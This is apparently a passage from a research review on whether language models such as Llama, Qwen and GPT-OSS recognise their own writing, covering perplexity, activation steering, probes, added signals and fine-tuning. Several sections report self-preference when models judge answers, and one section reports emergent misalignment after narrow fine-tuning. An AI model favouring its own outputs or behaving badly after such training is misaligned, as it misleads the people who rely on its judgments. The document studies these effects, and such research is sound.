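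The comparison doesn't prove this, because post-training changes many things at once. A base model is generally worse at answering questions, so it could fail the test whatever information it had about its own style. Post-training also teaches a model what people like, which could include longer answers.

The results on DOLLY, where Llama's answers were usually the shorter ones, fit a general preference for longer answers better than self-knowledge. The correlation between relative length and the chat version's choices was 0.41, compared with 0.10 and 0.21 on the two sets of news summaries. If those choices had reflected knowledge of how long its answers to such questions usually are, the chat version should have chosen the shorter one more often.

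### Perplexity, a cue that Llama ignored

A model could also recognize its own text by perplexity, without knowing anything about its habits. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

A lower perplexity means a more predictable text. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every token 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Ackerman and Panickssery paired the chat version's own texts with human texts and checked how often its own text had the lower perplexity, and whether the ratio of the two perplexities was related to its answers.

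| Collection | Own text had lower perplexity | Correlation with answers |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 80% | 0.04 |
| XSUM | 54% | −0.01 |
| DOLLY | 64% | 0.06 |
| SAD | 99% | −0.04 |

The correlations are all close to zero. If Llama had relied on perplexity, they should be clearly negative, because it would claim its own text more often the more predictable that text was relative to the other. A model that always picked the more predictable text, however small the gap, could also produce a weak correlation. But that model would have been right 99% of the time on the SAD continuations, and Llama was far less accurate.

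### Isolating a self-recognition direction

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for a pattern in the chat version's activations that goes with claiming authorship. At each layer, the activation for a token is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is another list of the same length that can be added to it or removed from it. They built theirs in four steps:

1. They selected 734 pairs of human and Llama texts that Llama had already judged correctly and with high confidence.
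2. They asked about each text again, now with two answer options such as "A) Someone else" and "B) Me". They varied the wording and which letter meant "me". Llama was right about 68% of the time, and they kept the 290 pairs in which it got both texts right.
3. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, and subtracted the average for human texts from the average for Llama's own.
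4. They removed the part of this difference that reflected the answer words.

For the last step, they used simple prompts that told Llama to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words like "I" and "He". The differences between these prompts gave a second direction, n, which they removed from the first, d:

d′ = d − ((d · n) / (n · n)) × n

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with d = (3, 4) and n = (1, 0). Then d′ = (0, 4). This removes the 3, which reflected the answer words, and keeps the 4, which reflects everything else that differed between the two sets of texts.

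"Everything else" can include formatting. If Llama's texts had more bullets than the human ones, that difference would be part of d and remain after subtracting n, because the prompts used to compute n contain no texts by Llama or the human writers. The selection may even have strengthened formatting cues, since it kept only the pairs that were easiest for Llama. Cutting the texts to equal length leaves their layout and tone in place. The researchers could have removed formatting too by showing Llama the same texts with and without bullets and also subtracting the resulting direction.

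Even the answer words didn't disappear completely. When Ackerman and Panickssery added d′ and asked for the Roman numeral for one, with "A) V" and "B) I" as the options, Llama answered A, which they attribute to a remaining preference for that letter.

The texts that activated the direction most strongly suggest that it has more to do with tone than with Markdown. Nearly all of them were plain prose. The most positive activations came from cheerful, supportive passages, such as reassurance that it is fine to take things one step at a time, and the most negative came from irritable forum replies and technical abstracts. The direction seems to separate text that sounds like a chat assistant from text that doesn't, so another company's assistant might activate it just as strongly.

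### Steering what the model claims

Adding a multiple of the direction at layers 14 to 16, in the middle of the network, could make Llama claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make Llama deny having written any. When asked who wrote a news report about election lawsuits, the unmodified model suggested a journalist, while the steered model replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the direction at layer 16 had no effect in a control task about recognizing people's names, so the direction does more than make Llama say "yes".

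Removing the direction reduced Llama's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, again whether or not it had written the text. Ackerman and Panickssery take this as evidence that the model uses the direction when it claims to have written a text. But none of these interventions made Llama better at recognizing its own writing.

They also applied the direction only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer position. This "coloring" could change which of two texts Llama picked as its own. When they instead removed the direction from the texts, Llama became less confident of the right answer in 53–58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. So most of what Llama uses to judge a text must be outside this direction.

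The base version's activations also aligned slightly more with the direction when it read model-written texts. The strength of that alignment correlated with the answers only in the chat version, and only weakly (absolute correlations of 0.11 to 0.14). This fits the findings on length, which also suggest that the base version detects a difference between the texts but doesn't link it to itself.

### Reading the author from activations

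A researcher can train a classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations instead of relying on its answers. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models each summarize 8,192 BBC articles, averaged the activations over each summary's tokens, and trained a linear probe to distinguish a model's summaries from human ones.

The table compares the probes with a rule that treats lower perplexity as a sign of model writing. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random model-written summary as more model-like than a random human-written one, so 50% is chance.

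| Model | Probe, with article | Perplexity, with article | Probe, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 99.7% | 99.99% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.96% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

When the prompt includes the article and the instructions, a model's own summary has much lower perplexity than the human one, so perplexity distinguishes the two almost as well as the probe does. Without the article and instructions, perplexity is useless for the Llama models and misleading for Ministral, while the probes' scores drop by at most about one point.

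Markdown and stock openers can't explain these scores, because the prompt specified one sentence, or two at most, without a preface, labels, bullets or line breaks. Length might have contributed, since the human summaries averaged 25.7 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's 31.0 and Ministral's 44.0. As a stricter control, Ardoin and colleagues put all the text in lower case, deleted the punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length, which differed by fewer than 22 characters. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The remaining cues are mostly wording and the choice of facts.

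The term "self-recognition" overstates this result, because each probe only had to distinguish its own model's summaries from human ones. Ardoin and colleagues also tested each probe on other models' summaries. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B, still using that model's activations, distinguished Ministral's summaries from human ones with 98.7% accuracy, slightly higher than its accuracy on Llama's own summaries (98.0%). It apparently detects machine-written summaries in general. The probe for Ministral was more specific, with 99.9% accuracy on its own model's summaries and 77–81% on those by the Llama models. A stronger test would require a probe to distinguish Llama's summaries from Ministral's.

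A probe can succeed by using information that the model doesn't use in its answers. To find out whether a model's activations are especially informative about its own writing, researchers would have to train two probes on the same summaries, one using the activations of the model that wrote them and one using another model's.

### Signals that researchers add

In the second half of their study, Ardoin and colleagues deliberately put a signal into the text. As a model wrote, they added a random direction, with 99.7% of its entries set to zero, to the model's activations at every token. They gave two copies of the same model different directions and had both write answers. They then had an unmodified model read the answers and trained another classifier to use that model's activations to identify which copy had written each one.

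For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's F1 score was 99.1% on whole texts. Comparing the activations with the two directions, which required no training, identified the right copy 84.6% of the time, and 77.8% after another program had paraphrased the text. Ardoin and colleagues found no obvious trace of the signal in the wording, although it must have shifted word choice slightly to be detectable.

These scores measure detection of a watermark, not whether a model recognizes its ordinary writing. The two copies were the same model, so without the added directions a classifier would have had no consistent difference to find.

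### Editing the answer to match the activations

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make models' answers about authorship better reflect the information in their activations. The test texts were answers to questions on topics such as finance, medicine and law. Human experts, ChatGPT and three open models of about 8 billion parameters wrote these answers. When the open models judged whether they had written a single text, their average accuracy was between 39% and 49%. In their activations, however, their own texts formed a group fairly separate from texts by others.

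For each model, Zhou and colleagues summarized the activations of its own texts by 64 main directions, and did the same for another author's texts. Given a new text, they checked which set of directions its activation, h, aligned with more:

"own" if ‖V_ownᵀ h‖ > ‖V_otherᵀ h‖, otherwise "other"

They then pushed the activation towards the matching answer word, strongly enough for the model to output it. The table shows accuracy before and after this edit.

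| Other author | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46.2%, 99.5% | 45.0%, 67.3% | 63.6%, 98.3% |
| ChatGPT | 32.9%, 94.3% | 50.0%, 76.1% | 38.2%, 95.0% |
| Qwen | – | 49.7%, 63.5% | 45.4%, 86.3% |
| Llama | 31.9%, 65.7% | – | 48.0%, 72.5% |
| DeepSeek | 46.7%, 73.5% | 50.0%, 60.0% | – |

Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening an awareness that the models already had, but the added classifier makes the decision, and the editing only forces the model to report it. The same procedure could make a model report any classifier's output on any question.

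One proposed explanation for the models' original failure is that information is lost when a model turns its final activations into probabilities for the next word. But that loss happens with every question, including those that models answer well, so it can't explain why they fail at this one.

The higher scores don't show what separates the texts either. Zhou and colleagues describe no control for length or formatting. The open models may well have answered with lists and bold labels where the human experts wrote plain paragraphs. If so, Qwen's score of 99.5% against human authors would not be surprising. The lower scores between the open models would also make sense if those models format their answers similarly.

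### Teaching a model to recognize itself

Fine-tuning on authorship questions goes back to Panickssery and colleagues, who raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. They trained the models on pairs of news summaries, labeled with the right choice, and tested them on summaries of 500 other articles. Training on one of the two news collections also improved accuracy on the other. The summaries no longer had openers, bullets or numbering, so the models must have learned other cues, such as length or vocabulary.

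Panickssery and colleagues also trained models to judge the summaries' length, vowel count or readability, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. They did this to test whether the link between recognition and self-preference was a side effect of fine-tuning, and the resulting models followed the same trend as the others. These controls don't show which features a model trained on authorship uses. A model that had learned that its own summary is usually the longer one would still have scored well.

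St. Amand and colleagues tested how far such training carries over to other material. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B, with 100 examples per data set. In one experiment, they trained each model on pairs from one area and gave it the same paired test in the others. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training in the three other areas.

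| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| General chat | +15 | +30 | +18 |
| Sensitive questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |

The average effect is positive, but only general chat improved for all three models. Results were similarly uneven when the researchers trained on chat and changed the test format. After training in other formats, Qwen gained 56 points on pairs shown in the user's message, while GPT-OSS gained 2. Qwen must have started at 44% or lower to gain that much, so part of the gain may come from unlearning a misleading rule.

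### Training to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's chat answers as its own, and Qwen to claim those of the larger GPT-OSS 120B. The models learned this too, which suggests that training can teach a model to claim whatever style the examples label as its own. High accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that a model has discovered something about itself.

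The false label also affected the models' judgments of quality. The test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge ranks several models' answers. After training on real authorship in chat pairs, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average than before, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama ranked its own answers lower than before in five of seven training conditions. After training on the false label, GPT-OSS ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before, and Qwen ranked GPT-OSS's 0.33 places higher.

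St. Amand and colleagues read this as evidence that preference follows perceived authorship, because a general improvement in telling styles apart wouldn't favor the newly claimed model. But a model trained to choose a certain style for one question may also keep choosing it for others, regardless of who it identifies as the author.

### What transfer says about Markdown

Transfer from chat to code may show whether these models learned to look for Markdown, since headers and bold bullets should help little with a Python function. The code results in the table can't test this, because they average over training on chat, summaries and sensitive questions. The models with the false label were trained only on chat, so their code results can. On code, GPT-OSS gained 43 points at picking Qwen's solution, and Qwen lost 5 points at picking GPT-OSS 120B's.

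Neither result shows whether the model relied on formatting. Responses to programming requests often include an explanation around the code, with headers and lists, and St. Amand and colleagues don't describe removing any of this. GPT-OSS could have used the same formatting cues in chat and code, or switched to other surface cues such as comments. Qwen's failure doesn't prove that it relied on Markdown, since it may have learned phrases or a tone that are common in chat and absent from code.

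The summaries are a better test, because the prompt specified a single paragraph and no other text. After the same training on chat, GPT-OSS gained 28 points on summaries and Qwen gained 75. If the summaries followed that instruction, headers and bullets can't explain these gains, though length, wording and apparent quality still could.

A gain of 75 points also means that Qwen had picked GPT-OSS 120B's summary at most 25% of the time before training. It already told the two summaries apart fairly well, so reversing its choice would have produced much of the gain. On the sensitive questions, it gained 95 points, so it started at 5% or less. GPT-OSS 120B refuses most of those questions, and a refusal is a very visible surface cue.

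### Training that removes recognition

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can destroy self-recognition. They trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on narrow data such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice or insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly in quite different situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. It also lowered the models' accuracy at picking out their own news summaries to near chance. The only exception was Seed-OSS-36B after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences.

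Tagade and colleagues think that the training destabilizes the model's character, including its picture of itself. They cite their finding that training on authorship questions with random labels made misalignment worse in Qwen and Seed. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the result for Qwen, which became better at counting words after training on bad medical advice but still lost its ability to pick its own summaries. GPT-4.1 also lost this ability after training on insecure code, though it still mostly named its developer or model family correctly when asked who it was.

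But a model could also stop recognizing its own summaries without losing any self-knowledge. If it had been choosing the summary it thought was better, a change in what it considers good would be enough to change its choices. If the training changed how it writes, its old cues would no longer fit its new summaries. Tagade and colleagues note that their results on misalignment don't depend on whether the paired test measures real self-knowledge.

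### Training on one version and testing on the other

None of these studies trained a model on ordinary formatted text and then tested it on stripped text, or the reverse. The most direct way to find out which cues a fine-tuned model has learned to use would be to train one copy on the original pairs and another on the stripped pairs, then test both copies on both versions.

| Trained on | Tested on | If formatting is the main cue | If wording or structure is the main cue |
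|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | High | High |
| Original | Stripped | Near 50% | High |
| Stripped | Stripped | High only if other usable cues remain | High |
| Stripped | Original | Lower if formatting interferes | High |

The results would be most informative if the copy trained on original pairs learned the task but failed on stripped pairs, while the copy trained on stripped pairs succeeded on them. That would show that the stripped texts still contain usable cues, and that the first copy relied on formatting instead of learning them. If both copies failed on stripped texts, those texts might contain too little to learn from. The fourth test would show whether restoring the formatting misleads a model that has learned to recognize itself without it.

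The same design works for probes. Ardoin and colleagues report only a small change after removing capitals and punctuation, but they don't state whether they retrained the probe on the altered summaries. If they did, the result shows that other cues were enough, as with Sun and colleagues' retrained classifiers. If they applied the original probe, the result shows that it had not depended on capitals and punctuation.
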